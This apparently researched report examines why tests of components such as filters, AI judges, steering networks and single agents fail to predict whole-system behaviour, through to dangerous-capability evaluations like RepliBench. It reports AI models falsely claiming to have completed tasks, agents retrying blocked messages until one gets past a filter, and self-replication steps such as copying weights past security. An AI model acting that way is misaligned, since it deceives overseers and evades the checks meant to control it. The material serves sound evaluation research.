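Some engineers wanted to make critical software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the programs' outputs. Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, 1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each program had passed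 200 random tests, the researchers ran all of them on a million more and compared the results with those of a trusted version.

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with about 127 times expected if they had failed independently.

In one extreme case, a program from the University of Virginia failed 323 tests and one from the University of California, Irvine, failed 936. The California program failed every test that the Virginia program failed. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one, so c for this pair was above 1,000.

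The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had studied only one application. They concluded that voting might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

Some supporters of voting criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed their work. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, have since repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, varying the agent, the underlying model and the programming language. 48 programs passed the initial tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with the 115 expected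 if the programs failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 in the million tests for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But if the programs had failed independently, groups of three would have averaged less than one failure.

These results are a good reason not to assume independence, but they don't refute the proposal for self-driving cars. Programs written from one specification share its ambiguities and difficult geometry, while a camera and a radar respond to different physical signals. The concern applies more to the software that interprets those signals, particularly if developers train it on similar examples.

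### How often language models fail together

AI developers often use one language model to check another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

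Newer models show the same tendency. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, found that pairs among 38 models shared wrong answers more often than chance would predict. They used a compression program to measure how differently the models write. The most different pairs had about half as much excess agreement as the most similar ones, so choosing models that write differently reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) treats coming from different vendors as weak evidence that models are independent, because vendors train on overlapping public data, and recommends measuring the correlation again after every model update.

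A majority vote can do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was correct on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

For protective layers, whether two models miss the same danger matters more than whether they give the same wrong answer. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this on 560 agent actions that a safety layer should have blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the actions, and both missed the same 5.2%. In the beta-factor model, this gives a β of about 0.46, meaning nearly half of each judge's misses had a common cause. Only 1.3% of the actions got past both a set of fixed rules and an AI judge, about the rate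 expected if their misses were independent.

| What failed together | Predicted if independent | Observed | Observed ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 programs by students | 127 tests | 1,255 tests | 9.9 |
| 48 programs by AI agents | 115 tests | 429 tests | 3.7 |
| Two AI judges | 1.1% of actions | 5.2% of actions | 4.7 |
| Fixed rules and an AI judge | 1.4% of actions | 1.3% of actions | 0.9 |

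The last row suggests that the insurer would gain more from combining an AI judge with a conventional program than from adding a second AI judge. But this result is based on only seven joint misses, and no attacker was adapting to the defenses. The rules alone missed 53% of a separate set of actions that they weren't designed for.

Yang also found that a layer's own score doesn't show how much it adds to the whole system. Extra rules reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught nothing that a group of three AI judges had missed, so they made no difference to the combined system.

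### What separate tests leave out

The calculations so far require each component's error rate inside the running system. A component test measures that rate outside the system, where the inputs and connections may differ.

Suppose the insurer's filter blocks 99% of the records that reach it, but 2% of records leave in attachments that bypass the filter. The system then blocks 0.98 × 0.99, or 97%. If a new model starts putting 20% of records in attachments, the system blocks only 79%, while the filter still scores 99% in its own test. The calculation must therefore include how often the model's output bypasses the filter, which can't be measured by testing either part alone. Five parts can have up to ten such connections between pairs, and ten parts can have up to 45. Knight and Leveson noted that many faults in large systems occur between components, and their small programs could not show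 such faults.

Feedback also changes the rates. When the filter blocks a message, the agent may rewrite it and try again. If the filter misses 1% of harmful messages and the agent makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 9.6%. The chance could be higher if the agent learns from each blocked attempt what triggers the filter.

Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues accepted this limit in their proposal. They thought developers could test sensing on recorded data, but not planning, because a car's decisions affect what other drivers do. They didn't think a simulator solved the problem either, because it might predict accidents accurately for one way of driving but fail for another that confuses human drivers in a way nobody had simulated. The next section covers how errors accumulate in driving when each decision affects the next.

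### Tested parts and contracts between them

Weyuker (1986) described the general problem in *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy*, which sets out properties that any rule for deciding when a program has been tested enough should satisfy. One property, anticomposition, concerns two programs that run one after the other. Tests may be adequate for the first program, and the outputs it produces may be adequate tests for the second, yet the original tests may be inadequate for the two together.

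Suppose adequate testing means following every path through a program at least once. Two programs with two paths each may need only two tests each. Together they have four combinations of paths, and two tests can cover only two of them. A chain of ten such programs has 1,024 combinations.

The reverse can also happen, which Weyuker called antidecomposition. If a large program only sends lists that are already in order to its sorting routine, tests of the program can't show whether the routine sorts. Similarly, if the insurer reuses a filter because it passed end-to-end tests in another company's system, those tests may not have shown whether the filter works.

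Rosenblum (1997), in *Adequate Testing of Component-Based Software*, objected that Weyuker's two properties describe the worst case, because they state only that such programs exist. He proposed judging a component's tests by the inputs the larger system sends it. By this standard, testing the filter on 2,000 plain-text messages is inadequate if the agent sends it spreadsheets, but the test can leave out video if the agent never sends any. This standard is hard to apply to an AI agent because the developer may have to run the whole system to find out what it sends.

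Assume-guarantee contracts are a stronger answer to Weyuker. For each part, an engineer writes down the assumptions about its inputs and what its outputs are guaranteed to satisfy when those assumptions hold. If the first part's guarantee satisfies the second part's assumption, the second part's guarantee holds for the pair, and nobody has to test every combination. Systems with feedback need extra care because two parts' guarantees could depend on each other, with neither established independently.

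The insurer's filter might be guaranteed to block any record that doesn't belong to the recipient, assuming every message is plain text. The model's output isn't guaranteed to be plain text, so the insurer can tell that the two parts are incompatible without running the agent. The insurer could add a converter that turns attachments into plain text and rejects any it can't read.

Tests can't prove that a part always meets its contract, but they can estimate how often it fails to. If each of four parts breaks its contract in at most 0.1% of cases inside the running system, the whole system breaks its guarantee in at most 0.4% of cases, whether or not the failures are independent. This follows from the lower-limit formula used for the three-step task: 4 × 0.999 − 3 = 0.996. The formula is useful when there are few parts and each is very reliable, unlike in the earlier case of 20 steps at 95%.

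A language model rarely fits such a contract. The contract's assumption would have to describe which letters the model can handle, but a letter can contain anything. A person can understand an assumption such as "The letter contains no instructions aimed at the model", but no simple program can check it. The insurer could check it with another language model, but that model would miss some cases too.

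The guarantee is equally difficult because "the reply is accurate and reveals nothing private" has no exact definition that a program could test. A score of 99.9% on sample letters is only an average, and attackers or model updates can change how often failures occur.

Developers can more easily write contracts for the conventional software around the model. For example, the insurer's message tool could block any record whose policy number doesn't match the logged-in customer's. This guarantee doesn't depend on the model, so the insurer can test it separately and keep relying on it after a model update. But it would not have protected the wife in the earlier example, because her husband was still on the policy when he asked for the records.

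## Checking tests of parts against whole-system results: self-driving cars and AI agents

Some of the most direct comparisons between component-level and end-to-end tests of AI come from self-driving cars. A researcher can show a steering program recorded images and compare its steering angles with the correct ones. Engineers call this test open-loop, or offline, because the program's output doesn't affect which images come next. A researcher can also let the program steer a simulated car and check whether the car stays in its lane. This test is called closed-loop, or online, because each steering angle moves the car and so changes the next camera image.

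### Three steering networks tested both ways

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, tested three neural networks offline and online. The networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, came from a 2016 competition run by Udacity, an education company, and computed a steering angle from front-camera images.

The researchers built 90 scenarios in a commercial driving simulator. They varied 32 features, such as the weather, the shape of the road and the car's speed, so that every pair of settings appeared at least once. In the offline test, the simulator supplied the images and the correct steering angles, and a network passed if its average error was below 2.5°. In the online test, the network drove the simulated car and passed if the car stayed within about a meter of the center of its lane.

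They chose 2.5° to match the one-meter limit. A car at 30 kilometers per hour covers about 22.5 meters in 2.7 seconds, a cautious estimate of a driver's reaction time. If it points 2.5° off course over that distance, it ends up about a meter to the side.

Autumn's results were:

| | Offline test fails | Offline test passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car drives unsafely online | 36 | 40 | 76 |
| Car drives safely online | 1 | 13 | 14 |
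| Total | 37 | 53 | 90 |

Autumn drove unsafely in 76 scenarios and had passed the offline test in 40 of them, a false negative rate of 53%. The rate was 79% for Chauffeur (57 of 72) and 70% for Komanda (53 of 76). The two tests disagreed in 45.5% of scenarios for Autumn, 63.3% for Chauffeur and 60.0% for Komanda. For all three networks, the rank correlation between steering error and distance from the lane center was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that both tests ranked the scenarios in the same order, and 0 would mean no relationship.

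False positives were very rare. One Autumn scenario and one Komanda scenario failed offline and passed online, both narrowly. Ul Haq and colleagues concluded that these cars would have strayed too far on a longer road.

An offline failure was therefore a reliable sign of unsafe driving, but screening depends on passes being reliable. An offline pass was barely reassuring, since Autumn drove unsafely in 75% of the scenarios it had passed offline, compared with 84% of all scenarios. These figures also show that the networks drove poorly in the simulator, where they met rain, snow and fog as well as the sunny weather of the competition's test images. The results might be very different for a network that seldom fails.

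### How small errors add up

In one scenario, the network's error was below 1° in every image of the offline test, yet in the online test the car ended up more than 1.5 meters from the center of its lane. Errors can accumulate online because each new image comes from wherever earlier mistakes have put the car, whereas offline images come from the correct path regardless of the network's output. A car that points 1° off course drifts about 1.7 meters sideways in 100 meters.

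Errors can also grow, because once a car drifts, its camera records views that were rare in training. Suppose, with invented figures, that a network makes a serious mistake on one image in 1,000 while the car is on course, and that after the first mistake the car stays off course and the network gets every later image wrong. Offline, the network gets 0.1% of images wrong. In a 30-second drive at 20 images a second, the car has a 45% chance of going off course, and the network gets about 25% of images wrong on average.

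If the same network always recovered within ten images, it would get only about 1% wrong. Its offline score would be 0.1% in both cases. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, lists recovery, accumulating errors and the reactions of other drivers among the things an open-loop test cannot measure.

The insurer's agent also works in a loop. If it saves a wrong policy number in a customer's file, it will read that number again the next time the customer writes. A component test that gives the agent a clean file for each letter would never show this error carrying over.

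### Looking for conditions where the offline test is enough

Ul Haq and colleagues then tried a more modest substitution. They looked for conditions in which the two tests nearly always agreed, so that engineers could skip the simulation there. A simulation took up to 20 or 30 minutes, and the 32 features allowed more than four billion combinations, so the researchers could try only a tiny sample. They used one algorithm to pick out the features that seemed to matter and another to turn them into rules, then checked each rule by running more scenarios that fitted it. The whole project used more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation.

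The most promising rule for predicting agreement concerned Chauffeur on straight roads with paved surroundings. At first the tests agreed in 90% of such scenarios (±18 percentage points), but with more scenarios the figure fell to 71% (±10 points). No other rule did better, and an engineer who relied on this one would get the wrong verdict more than a quarter of the time.

Rules that held for one network also failed to carry over to another. On curved roads, Autumn's offline and online results disagreed 95% of the time. Chauffeur's agreed slightly more than half the time, because it steered so badly on curves that it often failed both tests. Ul Haq and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use offline results to cut the cost of online testing.

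The fall from 90% to 71% is a warning to anyone looking for a similar shortcut. If the insurer searches last year's records for kinds of letter on which its component tests were always right, it will probably find some by chance. It needs to check the tests on new letters of those kinds before relying on them.

### A replication with the opposite result

*Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2023) repeated an earlier version of the study with two of the three networks and found that the tests mostly agreed. The paper made three criticisms of the original study. The original paired real and simulated images by steering angle, so the paired images could look quite different. It took the correct angles from an autopilot that followed a different path from the network's, so those angles were correct for images the network might never have seen.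 It also averaged the error over a whole drive, so long stretches of good steering could hide a few seconds of bad steering.

Stocco and colleagues tested a simulated car and a physical one, a radio-controlled model with a top speed of about 5 kilometers per hour that drove on a printed track 11 meters long. They used an image-translation network to produce simulated images that closely resembled the real ones. When a car left the track, they measured the steering error only over the previous three seconds, or 63 images. For each image, they found the most similar training image from the same part of the track and compared the car's steering angle with the one a human driver had chosen there.

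To make the cars fail, the researchers degraded the camera images in 18 ways, with effects such as fog, blur and noise. They compared 18 failed drives with 18 safe ones for each car:

| Car | Failures the offline test missed | False alarms | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn, simulated | 2 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 94% |
| Chauffeur, simulated | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 100% |
| Autumn, physical | 2 of 18 | 4 of 18 | 83% |
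| Chauffeur, physical | 0 of 18 | 5 of 18 | 86% |

When the offline test again averaged over whole drives, it missed roughly half of the simulated cars' failures, so the changes to the method explain most of the improvement. The false alarms came partly from differences in driving style. In one, the network began a left turn slightly earlier than the human driver had, which counted as a large error even though the car was safe.

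But an engineer can choose the three seconds before a failure only after learning that the car failed, and the images from those seconds come from the closed-loop test itself. The method is good for explaining a failure, but it can't replace the end-to-end test.

To predict failures, the engineer would have to check every three-second window of every drive, which would cause many more false alarms. If each safe window had a 2% chance of setting off the alarm, independently of the others, a safe five-minute drive with 100 windows would have an 87% chance of at least one false alarm.

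The choice of drives also made agreement easier. Every failed drive had degraded images and every safe drive had clear ones, so a test that only recognized fog or blur would have scored perfectly without measuring the steering. The study had no drives in which the car drove safely despite degraded images, or failed with clear ones because small errors added up.

The two studies are compatible. Stocco and colleagues showed that a network steers badly just before it leaves the road and that an average over the whole drive can hide this. Their criticism of the autopilot's angles is fair, and the offline test may be somewhat better than it appeared from the original figures. But someone deciding whether to skip the simulation needs to know in advance which drives will fail, and the replication didn't test that.

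### Newer driving systems

Both studies are dated because their networks only steered. Current systems plan a path through traffic, and researchers have designed better open-loop scores for them. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for systems that had undergone both open-loop and closed-loop tests.

The traditional open-loop score is the distance between the planned path and the path a human driver took. Across seven systems, its rank correlation with closed-loop driving was −0.36. A perfect predictor would have a correlation of −1, because a smaller distance is better, and a correlation this weak could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues also cite a small network that matched the best traditional scores on a widely used set of recordings, although it received only the car's own speed and acceleration and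 no information about the road.

A newer benchmark, NAVSIM, scores what the planned path would lead to over the next four seconds:

score = no collision × stays on the road × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12

Because the first two terms multiply everything else, a crash reduces the score for that scene to zero. The other vehicles follow recorded paths, so they don't react to the car. Bench2Drive, the closed-loop benchmark, has 220 short simulated routes on which other vehicles do react. The score for each route is the share of it that the car completes, multiplied by penalties such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.7 for driving too slowly.

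Eight systems had results on both:

| System | Open-loop score (rank) | Closed-loop score (rank) | Routes without an infraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 (1) | 83.0 (2) | 60% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 (2) | 89.2 (1) | 70% |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 (3) | 66.8 (5) | 42% |
| VADv2 | 89.3 (4) | 76.2 (3) | 50% |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 (5) | 73.9 (4) | 50% |
| WoTE | 88.3 (6) | 61.7 (6) | 31% |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 (7) | 60.0 (7) | 30% |
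| UniAD | 83.4 (8) | 45.8 (8) | 16% |

The squared differences between the ranks add up to 8, so the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 8)/(8 × 63), or 0.90, far higher than the traditional score's correlation. With only eight systems, though, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.53 to 0.98 by a standard approximation, and the same system's closed-loop score can vary by about five points from run to run.

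Even when the correlation is good, predictions for individual systems can also be far off. SparseDriveV2 and SafeDrive are 0.4 points apart in the open-loop test, yet SparseDriveV2 finished 70% of its routes without an infraction and SafeDrive only 42%. SafeDrive had the best collision score of all eight systems, but Wang and colleagues think it drove too cautiously. Driving slightly too slowly makes little difference over four seconds, but on a longer route the car may miss a green light, wait through the red and run out of time.

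Taken separately, the collision score predicted closed-loop results weakly (0.45) and the progress score much better (0.83). *iPad* (2025), which presents another driving system, tested 20 saved versions of each of two variants and found that versions with better collision scores tended to drive worse in the closed loop. The researchers suspected that this happened because the recorded vehicles, unlike real ones, did not react to the car.

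A developer comparing versions of one design may have an easier task than a buyer comparing different designs. Wang and colleagues cite research at Waymo in which open-loop error predicted closed-loop failures within one family of designs but not across families. The *iPad* results show that the developer still has to pick the right score and check it, even within one design.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, describes scores like NAVSIM's as proxy evidence, not a substitute for closed-loop testing, and recommends using both. The closed-loop benchmark is itself a simulation, so doing well on it does not show that a system is safe on the road.

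### Retrieval, tool choice and the final answer

Language-model agents also work in a loop, because each search or tool call changes what they read next. Matched results are harder to find for agents than for cars. Many studies in the scoping review mentioned earlier, *Component Replacement in LLM Agents*, reported both a component's score and a whole-task result, but not necessarily for the same change to the agent.

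The reviewers examined 94 comparisons and diagnostic results from 42 studies in detail. Researchers had run the changed agent on whole tasks and measured the outcome in only 33 cases, and only 14 of those included a margin of error or a statistical test for the difference. In nine of the 33, the researchers had documented that what happened after the component's decision stayed the same. In two of those nine, the component's score and the task result moved in opposite directions. The reviewers chose the cases for being instructive, so these counts don't show how common such conflicts are.

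The review's examples include agreement, conflict and no clear relationship:

| Change to the agent | Component's score | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| New method of finding tools (HYSET) | Right tools in the top five: 83.1% → 84.8% | Tasks passed: 66.9% → 69.7% |
| Leaner selection of data fields (SchemaRouter) | Quality of the selection: 0.59 → 0.75 | Correct answers: 71% → 56% |
| Tool list of variable length (BoR) | Right tool chosen when listed: 87.1% → 93.1% | End-to-end accuracy: 73.3% → 71.7% |
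| New order for pieces of code (First-chunk) | Relevant file shown first: 50% → 70–72% | Correct file identified: between 2.8 points lower and 2.2 higher |
| No rollback after an error (Containing the Cascade) | Errors contained: 99.5% → 99.5% | Simulated tasks completed: 83.3% → 2.6% |

The variable tool list improved the component's score partly by changing which requests counted. The score counts only requests for which the right tool was on the list, since the agent cannot choose it otherwise. Dividing the end-to-end accuracy by the component's score implies that the fixed list included the right tool for about 84% of requests and the variable list for about 77%. When the right tool was listed, the agent chose it more often from the variable list than from the fixed one.

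In the last row, the agent could rarely finish its work because it had no way to return to an earlier state. The safeguard still stopped errors from spreading, so a test of containment alone would have shown no change.

Monitors that interrupt an agent can cause a similar problem. The review gives a formula for their effect on the share of tasks completed:

change = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Here p is the agent's failure rate without the monitor, r is the share of those failures that the monitor rescues, and d is the share of successes that it disrupts. Suppose a monitor rescues 30% of failures and disrupts 10% of successes. It raises the success rate by 10 percentage points for an agent that fails half the time, but lowers it by 2 percentage points for one that fails 20% of the time. A monitor that passed its tests could therefore start lowering the success rate because the agent has improved.

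A developer can also credit the wrong component for a real improvement. *Outcome Monitors* tested a monitor that warned an agent of faults and sent it information for recovering from them. With the monitor, the share of completed workflows rose from 10.9% to 28.1%. But warnings timed by the monitor raised completion by only 0.88 points more than the same number of warnings given at other moments, with a 95% range from −4.39 to 6.14. Most of the detectable benefit came from the recovery information, so a more accurate detector might have added very little.

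The insurer can avoid this mistake by testing combinations. Suppose it installs a new filter that also tells the agent why it blocked a message, and the share of letters handled correctly rises from 80% to 89%. If the old filter with the new explanations reaches 88%, the better filter has added only one percentage point. To find this out, the insurer has to test the whole agent with each of the three setups.

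Even a test of a complete task can be a poor guide to real use. Gorinova and colleagues report that coding agents solve more than 70% of the tasks on a common benchmark, while the owners of real software projects accept 35% to 64% of the changes agents propose. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing ten separate mental abilities, such as memory and reasoning, but say these tests can't replace end-to-end evaluations of a system in the setting where people will use it.

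### Teams of agents that share a goal

When a company uses several agents together, a test of one agent is a component-level test, however realistic it is. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such a test can miss by comparing a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders on the same programming job. All the agents ran on the same model.

One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27, at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged the other 73 at $500 each, the average would already be $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up to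 save money. In the other job, a news recommender, a limit on misinformation conflicted with a target for views.

The researchers ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times. The table shows how far the team's average safety score fell below the single agent's, in percentage points:

| Model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
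| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

Mythos Preview had the largest drop on one job and the smallest on the other. A developer could not have predicted the team's behavior from the single agent's score, or from how a team of the same model did on the other job. On ten consulting tasks, the researchers also found a clear gap for Opus 4.1 and smaller or less consistent gaps for the other models.

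To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished sepsis program on real patient records, to notice that it was missing cases, or to fix it when they did notice. The coders tended to stay within their own modules, and often nobody tested the modules together from end to end.

Across all five models, the single agent's sepsis score was 24 points higher than the team's. After the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the gap shrank to 4 points. On the news recommender it shrank only from 12 points to 10, so these behaviors account for much less of the gap there. The researchers observed these behaviors rather than assigning them, so even the sepsis result doesn't prove that the missing tests caused the gap.

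Having agents review each module didn't reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole program. The most reliable remedy was to put one coder in charge of the finished program's safety, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. On the sepsis job, this brought the teams up to about the single agent's level. The study covered only Claude models, and it used pairs of goals that couldn't both be met, which left unusually wide room for bad choices.

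### Agents that work for different people

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each serve a different person but have to share something, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. They built 77 scenarios in four simulated settings. They compared a team, in which each person had an agent and the agents could exchange messages, with one coordinator that served everybody. For two Claude models, the results in three of the settings were:

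| Setting and measure | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release, share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, patients booked successfully | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |

The clinic figures come from scenarios where the facts about a patient arrived over several calls. In the fourth setting, agents arranged shared meals and trips, and the coordinator honored one user's specific request about twice as often as the team did.

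When the team sharing the computing budget grew from four researchers to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. A test with four agents would have been a poor guide to how sixteen would behave.

In the meals and trips setting, many failures came from communication between the agents. The user's request was sent to the agent placing the order in at least 94% of the completed team runs, but that agent had the message in its context when it ordered in only 47% to 67% of them. A test that checked only whether the request was sent would have given a high score. The researchers then reran failed cases with a rule that blocked an order until the agent had read its messages. With the rule, 73% of the Opus 5 reruns honored the request, compared with 46% without it.

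Messages didn't always help. In the clinic, where agents could also read shared notes, Opus 5 teams successfully booked 81% of patients without a message channel and 70% with one. An evaluator who had seen the channel deliver every message in a test could easily have assumed that adding it helped.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) has an even simpler example of why individual behavior doesn't determine what a group achieves. Nine agents chose between two services, and the group could complete at most eight jobs, six at A and two at B. Suppose each agent chooses A 72% of the time. If the agents choose independently, the group completes about 7.4 jobs on average. If they all make the same choice, the group completes six jobs when they choose A and two when they choose B, which averages about 4.9.

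The researchers created a difference of this kind by giving all nine agents either the same number as input or different numbers. With OpenAI's Sol and Google's Gemini models, the agents chose each service at nearly the same rate in both conditions, but the groups' results differed markedly. As with filters that miss the same messages, an evaluator has to know how the agents' choices are related, and can't learn this by watching one agent at a time.

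Testing whole groups of agents takes many tokens and hours. According to Paliskara and colleagues, running 74 of their scenarios once with teams of Opus 5 agents uses about 3.4 billion tokens. Running every arrangement of agents one after another takes about 370 hours. An insurer that divides its agent into a reader, a researcher and a writer could start with a smaller test of all three together, rather than testing each one alone to save time and tokens. It could run them on a few dozen letters and check whether each agent has read what the others sent before it acts.

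## Checking tests of single steps against whole dangerous tasks

Evaluators of dangerous abilities often have to test single steps because they can't let a model try to spread copies of itself across the real internet or help a volunteer make a weapon. They split the threat into steps, test a safe version of each, and use the results to judge the whole.

Developers usually base this judgment on the steps a model fails. A model can't complete a task more often than it completes a necessary step, so if it keeps failing such a step, the developer can argue that it can't cause that kind of harm. This argument works only if Barnett and Thiergart's three assumptions hold, and some of the evidence below shows cases where they don't.

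### RepliBench: testing the steps of self-replication

UK AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of tests published in 2025, applies this reasoning to autonomous replication, in which an AI agent makes copies of itself that can spread across the internet. *RepliBench* uses a modified fault tree to identify what this requires. An agent would have to obtain its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), acquire money or computing power, install itself on new machines, and keep running there without humans regaining control.

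They divided these four abilities into 20 families of tasks. In one, the agent opens an account with a cloud-computing company, which includes simulated checks by email and text message. In another, it tries to copy a model's weights to a different server past security measures of varying strength. In a third, it tries to install a copy of itself on another machine, and the copy is then tested on whether it can do the same. All the tasks run in a closed test environment, with imitations of outside services such as payment processors where possible.

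The best of the seven models tested scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 when only the hardest versions counted. A task counted as solved if any of the model's ten attempts worked. If the attempts were independent, an agent that succeeded 7% of the time would score about 50%. The models were good at using cloud companies' websites and handling cryptocurrency. They failed completely at the kind of identity check banks use, and they struggled to set up lasting copies of an agent from scratch or to get past the more realistic defenses around model weights.

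The researchers concluded that a model that can't do all these tasks probably can't replicate itself, at least under their account of how replication would happen. They did not claim that a model that passed every test could replicate itself from start to finish, and they listed end-to-end tests with realistic security as future work.

Failing a single step rules out the whole task only if that step is necessary. The identity check blocks an agent from ordinary banking, but the same models could handle cryptocurrency and sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. A human accomplice could also open the bank account. Stealing a model's weights is necessary only when the developer keeps them secret, since anyone can download published weights.

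Some of the failures were also weak evidence about ability. AISI saw models claim to have finished a task when they had done nothing, refuse to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated, and skip parts that seemed ethically doubtful. An evaluator who counts these as failed steps may be recording what the model was unwilling to do in a test.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. By the summer of 2025, two models were above 60%. The models did best at the early stages, getting money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves and staying in place. By then, an argument that these models couldn't replicate had to rest mainly on the later stages. The institute also warned that its tasks were simplified and that a real agent would need to complete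 several actions in sequence without being detected.

### Two formulas from 2024

RepliBench doesn't produce a probability for the whole task. In 2024 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed ways to calculate one for agents that rarely or never succeed. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested two of these methods in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*. The methods and the models in that test are no longer current, but the methods' errors would affect any similar calculation today.

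The simplest estimate of an agent's chance of success is the share of full runs that succeed. If an agent succeeds once in 1,000 runs, the evaluator needs about 1,000 runs to see one success. The post *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods* points out that this method could require hundreds of thousands of runs of a task that takes several hours.

The milestone method divides the task into stages that the agent must pass in a fixed order. The evaluator starts the agent at each stage with the earlier stages already completed, using either a human-written solution or the agent's own work from a successful run. The evaluator then multiplies the pass rates for all the stages to estimate the pass rate for the whole task.

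Suppose a task has three milestones and the agent passes each 10% of the time. Its chance of completing the task is one in 1,000. An evaluator with time for 300 full runs has a 74% chance of seeing no successes. If the evaluator instead runs each milestone 100 times, the agent will pass each about ten times, and the estimate for the whole task will typically be wrong by about half its true value. With 300 full runs, the typical error would be almost twice the true value. Each milestone run is also shorter because it covers only part of the task.

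Expert best-of-N is for tasks that the agent can't complete even with milestones. At every step the model produces several possible actions, and the evaluator sorts them by how likely the model was to choose each one. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first that would make progress. If the expert picks number i, the method treats the model's chance of getting past that step alone as:

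1 / (i × (i + 1))

This gives 1/2 for the first action on the list, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. The estimate for the task is the product of the figures for all its steps.

### Precise estimates that were too low

Højmark and colleagues found that repeated estimates from both methods vary less than repeated estimates from full runs, and they proved this for milestones. But both methods also gave estimates that were too low.

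The researchers tested the milestone method on ten tasks that involved running code and solving logic and math problems, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o and sometimes with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. They ran each whole task and each milestone 100 times. When they counted a full run as a success only if the agent submitted every intermediate answer correctly and in order, the milestone estimates agreed well with the full runs, and only one task fell outside the method's 97.5% confidence range. When they counted any run that ended with the right answer as a success, seven of the ten tasks fell outside the range, and the milestone method consistently underestimated the agent's success rate.

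The agents were reaching the right answer without following the milestones. Suppose an agent completes a task by the expected route 10% of the time and by some other route another 15%. Its true success rate is 25%, but the milestone method will estimate 10%, and extra runs will only make that estimate more precise. Højmark and colleagues had chosen tasks in which each stage depended on the one before, which favored the method. They expected larger errors on complex work such as fixing a big program, where an agent could sensibly start with any of several problems.

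Expert best-of-N was worse, with estimates that were too low for every task and bore little relation to the true success rates. The formula never gives a step more than a 50% chance of success, even if nearly any action the model might take would work. A model that never makes a mistake would therefore get an estimate of at most 1 in 1,024 on a ten-step task. The method looks so stable partly because an expert who keeps picking the first action will keep producing the same wrong estimate.

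For a dangerous task, an estimate that is too low is worse than one that is too high, because it could lead a developer to release a model that should have been withheld. If the low estimate is also stable, the developer will trust it more, which makes such a release more likely.

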